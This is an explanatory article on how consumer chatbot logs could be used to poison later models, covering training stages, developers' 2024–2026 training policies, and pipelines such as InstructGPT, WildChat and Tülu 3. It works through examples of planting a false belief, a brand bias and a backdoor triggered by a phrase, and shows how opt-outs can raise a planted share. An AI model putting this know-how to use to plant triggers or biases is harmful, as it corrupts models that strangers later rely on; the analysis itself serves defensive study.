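# Poisoning future AI models through users' stored conversations

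## What does it mean to poison a model through its users' conversations?

Companies that run consumer chatbots keep records of what people type into them, and many use some of those records to train later models. Poisoning a model through its users' conversations means typing content into a chatbot in the hope that a model trained on the record, months or years later, will behave differently. This is a form of data poisoning, which means placing content in training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants.

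Suppose a person wants future chatbots to say that koalas hibernate, which is false. The person opens an account and asks the chatbot to shorten a paragraph about Australian wildlife that includes the claim. The chatbot's shorter version may keep the claim, drop it or correct it, and the user has limited control over which. The developer then saves a log containing the user's message, the model's reply and data about the account. Whether the developer may train on that log depends on its own policy and often on the user's settings. Under an opt-out policy, it may do so unless the user turns this off, so this person leaves the setting on.

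Later the developer assembles data for a new model. If it has more chats than it needs, it draws a sample, which may leave out the koala message. Software then cleans the remaining chats, for instance by stripping out names and phone numbers, removing near-duplicates and discarding chats that look abusive or worthless. The developer may also apply a per-account cap, a limit on how many examples from one account can enter the training set. The chance that one planted item gets through all these steps is its inclusion probability, and the attacker never sees whether the item got through.

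After the developer trains and releases the model, a stranger writing a quiz asks it what koalas do in winter. If the planted text changed the model enough, it wrongly answers that they hibernate. One message would almost certainly not be enough, because the model was also trained on many accurate pages about koalas.

### The stages of training

The effects the koala message can have depend on which stage of training uses it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) classifies attacks on AI systems in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). That report illustrates the stages with the pipeline behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built to follow instructions.

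Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of text, much of it raw material from the internet. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next a little more likely. Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. The volume of text offers some protection. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of text. A planted message of 130 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, would make up about one part in 85 billion of that. The share of training examples or training text that is planted is called the poisoning rate.

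Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show it example conversations and it learns to reproduce the replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. People are too slow to score every reply, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to do it, using comparisons in which people picked the better of two replies. The InstructGPT pipeline used far less data in these stages than in pretraining, but the data was of much higher quality.

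A stored chat could enter at any of these points. In pretraining it would be one more piece of text. In supervised fine-tuning it would be an example conversation, but developers can apply loss masking, which leaves some words of a transcript, usually the user's, out of what the model learns to reproduce. The koala claim would then affect the new model mainly if the chatbot had repeated it. In reinforcement learning the user's message might serve as a prompt for the new model to answer, with the old reply discarded. Two old replies to the same message might also be compared to train the reward model. Post-training uses smaller collections, so a planted chat makes up a larger share of them, but developers can also inspect them more closely.

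### What an attacker might want

The koala claim is a planted false belief, in the sense that the model states something untrue as fact. A second kind of goal is a bias about a named subject. For example, an attacker might want the model to recommend Larkfield, an invented brand of pencil, whenever someone asks what to draw with, even if no single answer contains an error. The third kind is a behaviour that stays hidden until something sets it off. For example, the model might answer normally but reply in rhyme whenever a message contains the phrase "marmalade Tuesday". Researchers call this kind of planted behaviour a backdoor, and the word, phrase or situation that sets it off a trigger.

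*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes triggers that are fixed strings, such as the letters "cf" that early experimenters inserted into sentences, from triggers that depend on meaning or style, such as a particular sentence structure. It also includes attacks that need no change to the input after the model's release. The koala claim and the pencil bias are of this kind, because a stranger's ordinary question is enough to bring them out. One measure the review uses to compare attacks is how closely a poisoned model matches a clean one on everything else. This matters because a backdoor that made the model worse at arithmetic, for example, would invite an investigation.

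In *AI Integrity*, a report on the national-security side of the problem, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) rank the possible goals by sophistication. They worry least about systematic political bias because they think standard evaluations catch it fairly easily. They consider simple backdoors feasible already. They rank secret loyalties highest, where a model works for the attacker's interests across many situations without a trigger, and they think models may become capable of this in the near future. Their ranking suits broad ideological slant better than it suits a small bias, such as a preference for Larkfield pencils. Questions about governments and elections will not detect that preference, and a small bias seems a more natural aim for somebody with a few chat accounts.

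### An ordinary user's access

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers on generative AI by what they control. An attacker with query access can send inputs to a running model and read its outputs, and one with training data control can insert or alter training examples. (An attacker might also control documents that the model reads while it runs, or the model's parameters.) In their scheme, query access allows attacks on a finished model, such as extracting its hidden instructions, while data poisoning requires training data control. A person with a chat account has only query access at the time of the attack, but if the developer later trains on the log, that person's messages also give them a small amount of training data control.

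A chat user can start adding to the stored conversations just by opening an account, without breaking into anything, and the resulting traffic can look much like any other customer's. Security advice tends to assume that access is harder to get. *Data poisoning*, by the security company Vectra AI, says that poisoning an internal training set first requires write access, obtained through compromised credentials, a service account with too many permissions, abused cloud rights or an insider. It therefore advises defenders to watch for the intrusion.

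Someone who tries to poison a model through their conversations has weaker access than much of the research assumes. Fendley and colleagues note that many papers on data poisoning grant the attacker knowledge of the victim's training procedure, which lets the researchers check in advance that an attack works against it. Someone typing into a consumer chatbot does not know which logs the developer will train on, at which stage of training, or alongside what other data. Vassilev and colleagues would call this a black-box attack, meaning one made with little or no knowledge of how the system works internally.

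The user also writes only half of the transcript. The closest category in the NIST classification is clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies a training example but somebody else supplies its label, the answer that the model should learn to give. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate it with malware detection, where attackers can submit any file to a shared scanning service but antivirus software assigns the label. In a chat, the reply serves as the label, and the developer's own model writes it. Clean-label backdoors typically need more planted examples than backdoors whose labels the attacker sets. That finding comes mostly from image classifiers and applies only loosely to chatbots, but it gives some reason to expect that poisoning a model through chats would also take more planted examples.

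A backdoor also needs somebody to type the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues write that, among attacks on predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), backdoors are the only ones in the literature that require control over inputs both during training and after release. A chatbot gives an attacker both kinds of control through the same text box. The attacker can plant "marmalade Tuesday" now and type it into the new model later, or choose a trigger that other users will type on their own.

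Several other ways of influencing a chatbot look similar from the outside:

- Prompt injection slips instructions into the text that a finished model is reading, and leaves the model's parameters as they were.
- A chatbot's saved memory is a set of notes that the product feeds back into one person's later chats, so planting something there changes that person's answers and nobody else's.
- A thumbs-up rating passes judgement on a reply that already exists and contributes no text of the user's own, although developers can train reward models on such ratings.
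- Text planted on web pages reaches the training set when a developer copies the public web, where outsiders can also find and read it, whereas a chat log sits on the developer's servers.

### Where NIST and OWASP place it

Standard classifications group attacks by the stage of a model's life in which they occur. A planted chat is hard to classify this way because the attacker acts on a deployed product, but the damage occurs when its successor is trained.

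Vassilev and colleagues resolve this by defining poisoning as interference with the training stage, and data poisoning as the kind in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The koala message falls under that definition, and their index has separate entries for backdoor poisoning and for targeted poisoning, which changes a model's behaviour on particular queries. For generative models, they class all of this as supply-chain attacks, along with the risk of building on a model that a third party has tampered with. Their discussion there focuses on web data, where an attacker can, for example, buy domains that a published dataset links to and replace the pages. They add that poisoning can also reach instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions and answers) and reinforcement learning from human feedback, since developers may deliberately gather that data from large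 numbers of people. Chatbot customers more or less fit that description, but Vassilev and colleagues do not mention stored conversations. Their index entry "Leaking information from user interactions" covers a different attack, in which users are tricked into giving away private details.

The best match in the NIST document is in its other half, on predictive AI. Vassilev and colleagues describe Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as the first real-world case of poisoning. Tay updated itself in real time from its conversations with users, and Microsoft took it down after less than 24 hours. Vassilev and colleagues group Tay with attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on a malware-scanning service, and observe that in each case the attackers made their poisoned samples after the system's release, counting on continuous updates. A developer that trains on stored chats also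 updates its model from users' conversations, but in large batches and after a long delay. The developer therefore has time to inspect the data, and the attacker can't quickly tell whether the attack worked.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, keeps a widely used list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. Its entry *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* lists three stages at which poisoning can occur: pretraining, fine-tuning and embedding, the conversion of text into numerical vectors that software can search. A planted chat could enter at either of the first two. The entry describes two related cases but does not mention planted conversations themselves. The first, a listed risk, is that users unknowingly put sensitive or proprietary information into their chats and the model later reveals it, which involves no attacker. In the second, an example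 scenario, an attacker inserts misleading data "via prompt injection" where filtering is inadequate, but OWASP does not specify whether the data ends up in a training set or only in the running model's input.

OWASP (2026) has since replaced that list, moving poisoning from fourth to fifth. Vectra AI quotes a sentence from the new entry that covers data corrupted by an "unsafe process" as well as by an adversary. Under that wording, a pipeline that trained on strangers' chats with poor checks might count as a failure even before anyone abused it.

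The omission could matter in practice. OWASP's 2025 entry warns that the risk is greatest with external data sources and tells developers to vet their data vendors. Chat logs come from the developer's own product rather than a vendor, so a team following this guidance could easily treat them as internal data, even though members of the public wrote one side of every conversation. OWASP does recommend keeping user-supplied information in a searchable database, where staff can correct it without retraining the model, but a developer that trains on its users' chats has already chosen a different approach.

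## Which developers train on consumer chats, and how have their rules changed since 2024?

As of late 2026, the rules for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all let the developer train on a personal user's chats unless the user opts out. Microsoft had a similar rule for its consumer chatbot, Copilot, until August 2026, when it released a new version of the app and promised not to train its foundation models (the large general-purpose models underneath its products) on what people type there. Companies have rewritten these rules several times since 2024, mostly to collect more data.

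### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI's main statement on training with ChatGPT conversations is *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Google's main statement for Gemini is the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which it revised in October 2026. Anthropic spreads Claude's rules over several pages, including *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* and *Is my data used for model training?*. xAI lets logged-in Grok users choose whether their content trains its models, according to a clause preserved by ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. The clause doesn't state the default setting, but *Does Grok train on your data?*, a third-party summary by BAA Atlas, lists it as on.

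The evidence for Meta AI is older. It comes from *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of company policies as of May 2025. That study is also the source for the entry on how long OpenAI keeps ordinary chats.

| Service | Training by default | How long the company keeps chats | Exempt from training | What it may still use after an opt-out | Source |
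|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Some indefinitely (May 2025) | Temporary chats; ChatGPT Business and Enterprise; the API (direct access for software developers) | The whole of any conversation the user rates | OpenAI; King and colleagues |
| Claude | Users must choose; the terms allow training unless they opt out | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Incognito chats; Claude for Work, Government and Education; the API | Rated conversations; chats flagged for safety review | Anthropic |
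| Gemini | Yes | 18 months, which users can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have read | Temporary chats | Feedback, with the last 24 hours of chats; anonymised data made from chats | Google |
| Copilot, new app | No training of foundation models | Until the user deletes them | All prompts, replies and files | Feedback, but not for foundation models | Microsoft |
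| Copilot, older app | Yes | 18 months | Work accounts; Microsoft 365 apps; signed-out users; under-18s; six countries | Chats, for safety work and general product improvement | Microsoft |
| Meta AI (May 2025) | Yes | Indefinitely | Private messages between people | No clear way to opt out | King and colleagues |
| Grok | Yes | Until the user asks for deletion | Private Chat | Chats from before the opt-out | BAA Atlas |

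A July 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, lists the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI as training on users' inputs by default. Its source for DeepSeek is the company's own terms of use.

If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training rates a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic has the same rule for Claude. It keeps the conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. Google collects the feedback along with the user's last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps.

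Anthropic has a second exception, for chats flagged for safety review. On its help page, it says it uses them to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its rules against misuse. Because those models are separate from the chatbot, a flagged chat used this way could affect how Anthropic screens future messages but not how Claude answers. The terms of service, as recorded in ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out Exception* (2026), are broader and allow Anthropic to train on flagged chats to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or "advance our safety research". That wording doesn't rule out an effect on Claude itself.

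Google also reserves the right to turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services, and no Gemini setting controls this use. A planted claim could survive in that data if Google keeps whole passages and only removes names, but not if the data consists of counts and categories.

Opt-outs differ in whether they cover past conversations. OpenAI and the older Copilot app apply them to future conversations, and BAA Atlas reports the same of Grok. Anthropic also stops using chats it has already stored, as its *How do I change my model improvement privacy setting?* explains. It does not remove them from training runs that have already started or models it has already trained.

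The main business products are exempt from this training. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which organisations get by default the privacy that consumers must ask for. But the exemption covers only what a business's staff type in. If their chatbot runs on a model trained on consumer chats, they are as exposed to content planted in those chats as anyone else.

A company may do less than these documents allow. OpenAI says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, and Google says that it uses saved activity to train generative models. Anthropic mostly says that it "may" train on chats. King and colleagues found no policy that explained how a developer stores and processes chats before training, so someone who read every policy still could not tell how likely any one chat was to be used.

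### Changes in 2024

In July 2024 the social network X added a setting that let it train its chatbot, Grok, on users' posts and their "interactions, inputs, and results with Grok" (Geo News, 2024). TechRadar's *X is now using your posts (and more) to train its Grok* noted that the setting was on by default. Users could turn it off, or make their accounts private to keep their posts out of training, an exemption X still promises. One account could therefore contribute training text through both public posts and chatbot conversations.

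In August 2024, Microsoft announced in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* that it would soon train the models in Copilot on consumer data from Copilot, its search engine Bing and its news site MSN. It planned to introduce opt-out controls in October and to wait at least 15 days after telling users about them before it began training. It would use data only from signed-in adults. Microsoft hoped, among other things, that its models would learn colloquial phrases and local references from Copilot conversations. The models could presumably also learn phrases that users had made up.

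Axios' *What Microsoft's AI knows about you* (2024) reports that, by November, Microsoft said it trained on consumer Copilot data in certain countries, including the United States. At that time, opting out excluded a person's past, present and future data. In the older app's help pages, Microsoft now promises only to exclude future conversations, so the protection has narrowed.

Microsoft's 2024 plan to train on Copilot chats excluded the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) "until further notice". Microsoft said it was moving market by market, partly to comply with privacy laws. For the older app, it now lists Brazil, China (apart from Hong Kong), Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam as excluded. No European country is on the list, which suggests that Microsoft later extended training to Europe.

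### Anthropic and Google in 2025

Until late 2025 Anthropic, unlike its competitors, trained on Claude conversations only if users had opted in, sent feedback or written something that was flagged for review. In August 2025 it announced that this would change for Free, Pro and Max accounts, including when they were used with its coding tool, Claude Code. New users would choose a setting when they signed up. Existing users would see a pop-up and would have to choose by a deadline to keep using Claude. Anthropic first set the new policy to take effect on 28 September, then moved the date to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

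Whether Anthropic's rule counts as opt-out depends on whether one looks at the pop-up or the policy text. Anthropic presents the rule as a choice each user makes, and users who must answer a pop-up get more warning than X's users, whose box was ticked in advance. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) compares the old and new policies and concludes that Anthropic moved from opt-in to opt-out, because the new text allows training unless the user disables it. The change makes no difference to someone hoping to plant content, who would agree to training under either rule.

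Anthropic limited the change to new or resumed chats, so it did not cover 2024 conversations that users never reopened. Anthropic also excluded chats that users deleted before a future training run. Commercial customers were exempt, including those using Claude through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

In the same announcement, Anthropic extended its retention period for chats from 30 days to five years, except for users who declined training. It could therefore still use a chat written on 8 October 2025 to train a model in the autumn of 2030. Anthropic could in principle train several generations of Claude on one planted conversation, compared with one at most under a 30-day limit.

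Google changed its own setting at about the same time. BGR's *How To Stop Google Gemini From Training On Your Personal Chats* reported that "Gemini Apps Activity" would be renamed "Keep Activity" and would work as before. Techyes' *Google gemini ai automatic memory privacy update* added that from 2 September 2025 Google would use a sample of the files and photos people uploaded, and that the setting would stay off for anyone who had already turned it off. Google's October 2026 notice also covers uploads when the setting is on. Under that notice, Google treats audio, video and screen-sharing from spoken conversations separately and does not train on them by default.

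Uploads matter because a file can hold far more text than most people would type into a chat. Microsoft's rules for uploads also moved toward allowing more training. King and colleagues read the May 2025 rules as excluding the contents of uploaded files from training, but the older Copilot app's help page now lists "the images or files you upload" among the training data.

### GitHub and Microsoft in 2026

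Microsoft's code-hosting service, GitHub, has a separate assistant for programmers that is also called Copilot. On 25 March 2026, GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that GitHub would begin training on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans on 24 April unless users opted out. The Business and Enterprise plans were exempt. Students and teachers who get the Pro plan free were also exempt, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*. Users who had already opted out of letting GitHub collect this data for product improvement did not have to opt out again.

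The data GitHub may collect includes prompts, comments, file names, the code around the cursor, ratings of suggestions, and suggestions that the user has accepted or modified. A programmer who edits a suggestion has partly written it, whereas a chat user doesn't write the chatbot's replies.

GitHub does not train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning code that is sitting in storage. However, it can train on code that Copilot processes while someone is working in a private repository, unless that person opts out.

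GitHub justified the change by saying that training on data from Microsoft employees had led programmers to accept more of the assistant's suggestions in several programming languages. It published no figures, but it was reporting that interaction data noticeably changed how its model behaved, and planted content relies on the same effect.

Anthropic revised its privacy policy again in July 2026 but left users' choice about training unchanged. In August, *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* (Herrera, 2026) reported that Microsoft was combining its separate Copilot products into one app. By contrast with Anthropic, Microsoft states that personal users' prompts, responses and file contents in the new app, available since 18 August, "aren't used to train foundation models". It says the same of feedback, so the new Copilot is stricter about feedback than ChatGPT, Claude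 or Gemini. The app's privacy controls include no switch for model training.

ConductAtlas (2026) compared Microsoft's general privacy statement before and after the merger. The July version included a sentence allowing Copilot data to help train AI models in some markets unless users opted out, which Microsoft removed from the September version. The merger may be the reason, since Microsoft already kept conversations in its Microsoft 365 office apps out of training, and a single app is simpler to run under one rule.

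The new promise covers only foundation models. The September statement still lets Microsoft use conversations to improve Copilot, which could include training smaller models for narrower jobs. The old rule still applies to anyone who has not moved. Microsoft redirects web users automatically, but people with the phone app have to download the new version. The promise also does not remove whatever earlier models learned from Copilot chats between 2024 and 2026.

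### The Stanford study of six developers

King and colleagues made the fullest independent comparison of these rules. They chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by one estimate account for nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed the links to narrower policies and help pages. They also opened new accounts to find documents that appear only during sign-up or inside the chatbot, and collected 28 documents in all. They coded the provisions by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, along with others they devised for AI training. A second team member reviewed each person's coding.

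King and colleagues' main finding is that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. For five of them, this rests on fairly direct wording. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may use interactions to improve its AI models. Their summary table therefore lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified".

They count Anthropic among the six even though its policy in May 2025 still required users to opt in. Anthropic announced its change before the study came out, and King and colleagues updated that one entry. The Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic as not training by default in July 2025, and that was correct at the time. (A footnote in the Stanford study describes the change backwards, as a move from opt-out to opt-in, but the main text and the table have it the right way round.)

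King and colleagues list Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. Elsewhere they write that all six developers appear to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations and quality checks. These statements are consistent if the first refers to ordinary chats and the second to special cases.

They also conclude that four of the six developers appear to train on children's chats. Google does so for teenagers who opt in. King and colleagues infer this for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI because they found that these companies accept users from age 13 and describe no separate treatment for them. The inference is weakest for Amazon, which the study's table lists as not allowing teenage accounts. Microsoft accepts teenagers but does not train on their conversations, and Anthropic does not accept anyone under 18. OpenAI has since given parents control of the training setting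 on linked teenage accounts.

### What the rules mean for an attacker

On a service that trains by default, an attacker only has to leave the training setting on, as in the koala example. The exceptions for feedback and flagged chats give the attacker little extra access, because they apply to people who have opted out.

Opting out keeps a user's own chats, such as medical questions or draft letters, out of a future model's training data, but it leaves in everyone else's, including an attacker's. As honest users opt out, the attacker's chats can become a larger share of the data that remains.

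Suppose a developer holds one million ordinary chats and 100 planted ones, and draws 50,000 of them at random for training. If nobody opts out, about one chat in 10,000 is planted, so the sample will contain five planted chats on average. If the people who wrote 40% of the ordinary chats opt out, the 100 planted chats remain alongside 600,000 ordinary ones. The last row below shows what would happen under an opt-in rule if the attacker and the writers of only 5% of the ordinary chats agreed to take part.

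| Rule and response | Ordinary chats left | Planted chats | Planted share | Planted chats expected in a sample of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opts out | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,001 | 5.0 |
| 40% opt out | 600,000 | 100 | 1 in 6,001 | 8.3 |
| 5% opt in | 50,000 | 100 | 1 in 501 | 99.8 |

If opt-outs remove a fraction *q* of *N* ordinary chats but leave all *a* planted chats, the planted share is *a* / ((1 − *q*)*N* + *a*). When planted chats are rare, this is roughly 1 / (1 − *q*) times the original share. An opt-out rate of 40% raises the share by about two thirds, and a rate of 90% raises it about tenfold.

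The middle row probably overstates what happens under opt-out rules because, as King and colleagues point out, most people leave default settings unchanged. The effect also shrinks if chats are a small part of the training data. If the million chats were part of a training set of 100 million examples, losing 40% of the ordinary chats would raise the planted share of the whole set by only about 0.4%. If the developer replaced the missing chats with clean text from elsewhere, the share would not change. The number of planted chats would be 100 in all these cases.

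The last row implies a trade-off for privacy policy. King and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require developers to ask for consent before training on chats, and their privacy argument is good. But an opt-in rule would make the pool of chats much smaller, and an attacker could still opt in. Each planted chat would then have more influence unless the developer relied less on chats or checked them more closely. A smaller pool would take less work to check. Microsoft's rule for the new Copilot avoids this problem for its foundation models because it excludes everyone's chats, including an attacker's.

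## How does a stored conversation become training data?

Company policies don't explain how developers prepare chats for training, but some research papers and engineering posts describe a whole pipeline and give figures for it. In most of these pipelines, only part of a conversation reaches the new model, often just the user's request or just the chatbot's reply.

### InstructGPT's customer prompts

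*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. Most of the prompts used to train it came from customers trying earlier versions in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. OpenAI told these customers in a recurring notice that it could train on their data. It left out prompts sent through customers' own products.

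The team then looked for near-duplicates by checking whether prompts shared a long opening passage, and kept at most 200 prompts per user ID. It also filtered the training prompts for personal information and dropped any longer than about 1,000 tokens. The remaining prompts went into three separate training sets.

| Stage | Prompts by contractors | Prompts by customers | Customers' share | Source of the replies |
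|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% | Contractors wrote them |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% | OpenAI's models wrote them and contractors ranked them |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% | The model in training wrote them |

Customers supplied the requests but not the answers. If the koala paragraph had reached the supervised training set, a contractor would have written the shorter version and might well have kept the false claim, since OpenAI told contractors at that stage to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness.

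The reinforcement learning set contained about six prompts per customer on average. A customer who reached the cap of 200 prompts would have written about 0.6% of the set.

### From shared chats to open models

Open models make it possible to trace users' conversations into a finished model. An early example is the chatbot Vicuna, which learned from ChatGPT's replies in conversations that people had posted on a website called ShareGPT. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), university researchers collected about 70,000 of these conversations through public interfaces. They removed some inappropriate or low-quality samples, cut long conversations into pieces and fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's base model, on the rest.

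Opting out of training in ChatGPT restricts what OpenAI does with its own copy of a conversation, but anyone can collect a transcript that the user posts online. A developer crawling the web for pretraining text could pick it up without looking for chats. Users also choose which conversations to post, and could leave out any in which the chatbot corrected a false claim.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* with clearer consent. They offered free access to chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats recorded and shared. Users didn't need an account. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the service logged 2,713,695 turns, each consisting of a user's request and the chatbot's reply.

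The researchers had to reassemble these turns into conversations by matching the text, the users' IP addresses and browser details, which gave them 1,054,528 conversations. They held back 14,743 for a benchmark and published the other 1,039,785 after using software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web links. They left in abusive material for others to study. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.46% of the user turns as toxic.

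Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on the first few months of the data, using Vicuna's training code. It scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-bench, a chatbot test graded by GPT-4, compared with 6.13 for Vicuna and 6.26 for Meta's chat version of Llama 2. Lightly processed conversations with strangers could therefore compete with more carefully prepared data, at least for small models in 2023.

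*Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, trained an open model partly on stored conversations. The team rejected ShareGPT because its users had never agreed to have their posts used for training, and chose WildChat instead. It started with 241,307 conversations in which GPT-4 had written the replies and used 100,000 of them for supervised fine-tuning, where they made up 10.6% of the 939,344 prompts.

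The team deleted empty messages, conversations containing certain keywords such as "OpenAI", and conversations that overlapped with its test questions. It generally kept GPT-4's replies. If someone had typed the koala request into WildChat's GPT-4 service in 2023, and the conversation had been sampled and kept, Tülu 3 would have learned to reproduce GPT-4's answer in 2024. A GPT-4 conversation had roughly a 41% chance of being included, and GPT-3.5 conversations had none.

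WildChat also supplied 100,000 of the 425,145 prompts in the pool for preference tuning, a later stage in which the model learns to favour the better of two replies. Tülu 3 and other models generated new replies for this stage, so it used WildChat users' messages without their original answers, which the earlier stage had kept.

The team tested how much the chats helped by training a small version of the model without them. The average benchmark score fell from 60.1 to 58.9. The score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, fell from 12.4 to 7.5. The safety score rose from 93.1 to 95.2. On this evidence, a developer that dropped user chats to avoid poisoning would lose some conversational quality but not much else.

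### Which words the model learns from

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both train a model to predict the next token, but they can count different tokens. If a transcript consists of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

*L* = −Σ *m*ᵢ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The mask *m*ᵢ is 1 if the model is trained to produce that token and 0 if it is not.

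In pretraining, *m*ᵢ is normally 1 for every token, so the user's words count as much as the chatbot's. With loss masking, it is 0 for everything the user wrote. LMSYS trained Vicuna this way. A copy of the training code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, finds where each user message begins and ends and overwrites those positions with a value that means "ignore". In WildChat, the average user message has 296 tokens and the average reply 441, so a mask would exclude about 40% of the text.

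Suppose the koala user sends a 40-token message asking the chatbot to shorten a paragraph. The paragraph says that koalas live in eastern Australia, eat eucalyptus leaves and hibernate in winter. The chatbot's 15-token reply keeps all three claims.

**In pretraining**, all 55 tokens count toward the loss, and "hibernate" appears twice. The first time is in the user's message, where a model that has already learned about koalas might give the word a probability of only 0.001. The loss on that word is then 6.9, and training strongly raises the word's score. The second time is in the reply, where the model can copy the word from the user's message and might give it a probability of 0.95. The loss is then only 0.05, which leaves almost nothing to learn. Nearly everything the model learns about koalas from this transcript therefore comes from the user's sentence.

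**In supervised fine-tuning with loss masking**, only the 15 tokens of the reply count toward the loss. The model still uses the user's message to predict the reply, but it does not learn to write that message. Since the reply only repeats what the user said, the model mostly learns to keep a claim when it shortens a text. That may have little effect on its answer when someone else asks what koalas do in winter, because the question contains no claim to copy. The model would learn more about koalas from the chat if the chatbot had mentioned hibernation unprompted.

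Masked words can still affect training because the model learns which replies go with which messages, and a backdoor depends on that link. If "marmalade Tuesday" appears in the user's messages and the replies to them rhyme, the model can learn to rhyme when it sees the phrase without learning to write the phrase itself.

**In reinforcement learning**, the model isn't trained to reproduce any of the 55 tokens. The user's message sets a task, the model writes several new versions of the paragraph, and a reward model scores them, which determines what the model learns. If a version that corrects the mistake scores best, the planted message trains the model to correct people who say that koalas hibernate. If the reward model gives higher scores to summaries that stick closely to the original, versions with the false claim may score best.

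The length of a reply can also affect how much weight it has in training. The Tülu 3 team weighted every token equally during supervised fine-tuning, because this generally worked better in its early experiments than weighting every example equally. Under that rule, a reply of 600 tokens has ten times the total weight of a reply of 60.

### New replies to old messages

Developers often keep the user's message from a stored conversation and have a stronger model write a new reply, because replies go out of date faster than requests. A question from 2023 may still be useful for training, but GPT-3.5's answer to it is a poor example for a newer model.

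*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a later family of models from the Allen Institute, describes using WildChat prompts to train a version that reasons at length before answering. The team had DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, write both the reasoning and the answers. It then removed or reduced the number of certain requests, such as image generation and simple greetings, because this improved the model's behaviour. WildChat prompts accounted for 83,054 of the roughly 2.27 million training examples (3.7%) for the smaller of the two models, which has 7 billion parameters.

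WildChat supplied a much larger share of the prompts for preference tuning, 40,701 of 200,000, or about 20%. The preferred reply to each prompt came from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, and the rejected reply came from a very small one. Neither stage used the original chatbot's replies.

*WILDCHAT-50M* (2025) also keeps the users' prompts and adds only new responses. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2025) kept only the users' messages from WildChat because they were training a Llama model and did not want it to learn from OpenAI's outputs. They used Llama to generate the missing replies from the surrounding conversation.

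This step discards whatever an attacker persuaded the original chatbot to write. The koala claim would remain in the request, and a newer model's response might or might not repeat it. The attack is probably less likely to work if the newer model is more accurate about koalas than the original chatbot, but it might be more likely to work if the newer model follows users' instructions more literally.

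### Learning from how users react

Some recent methods also use what the user says after the model replies. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the user messages in WildChat and found that in 26.51% of them, the user retried an earlier request and added feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

One of their methods turns this feedback into training pairs. A model reads the original reply and the user's follow-up, then writes a revised reply. Training teaches the model to prefer the revision to the original. If the chatbot had left out the koala claim and the user had written "you forgot the hibernation", the revision would probably include the claim. The researchers discarded any revision that a reward model scored below the original, and found that filtering for quality was essential with such noisy data.

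Their other method covers requests without any follow-up. It generates 64 candidate replies, and a reward model picks the best and worst using a short description of the user's tastes, drawn from their earlier chats. The chatbot also receives this description during training, so what it learns from one user may apply mainly to people with similar descriptions.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both rewriting and reward models. For each old reply, their method asks how likely the model would have been to write each token, first given only the conversation up to that point and then given the user's next message as well. The difference sets how training treats that token:

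*A*ᵢ = log [*p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁) / *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)]

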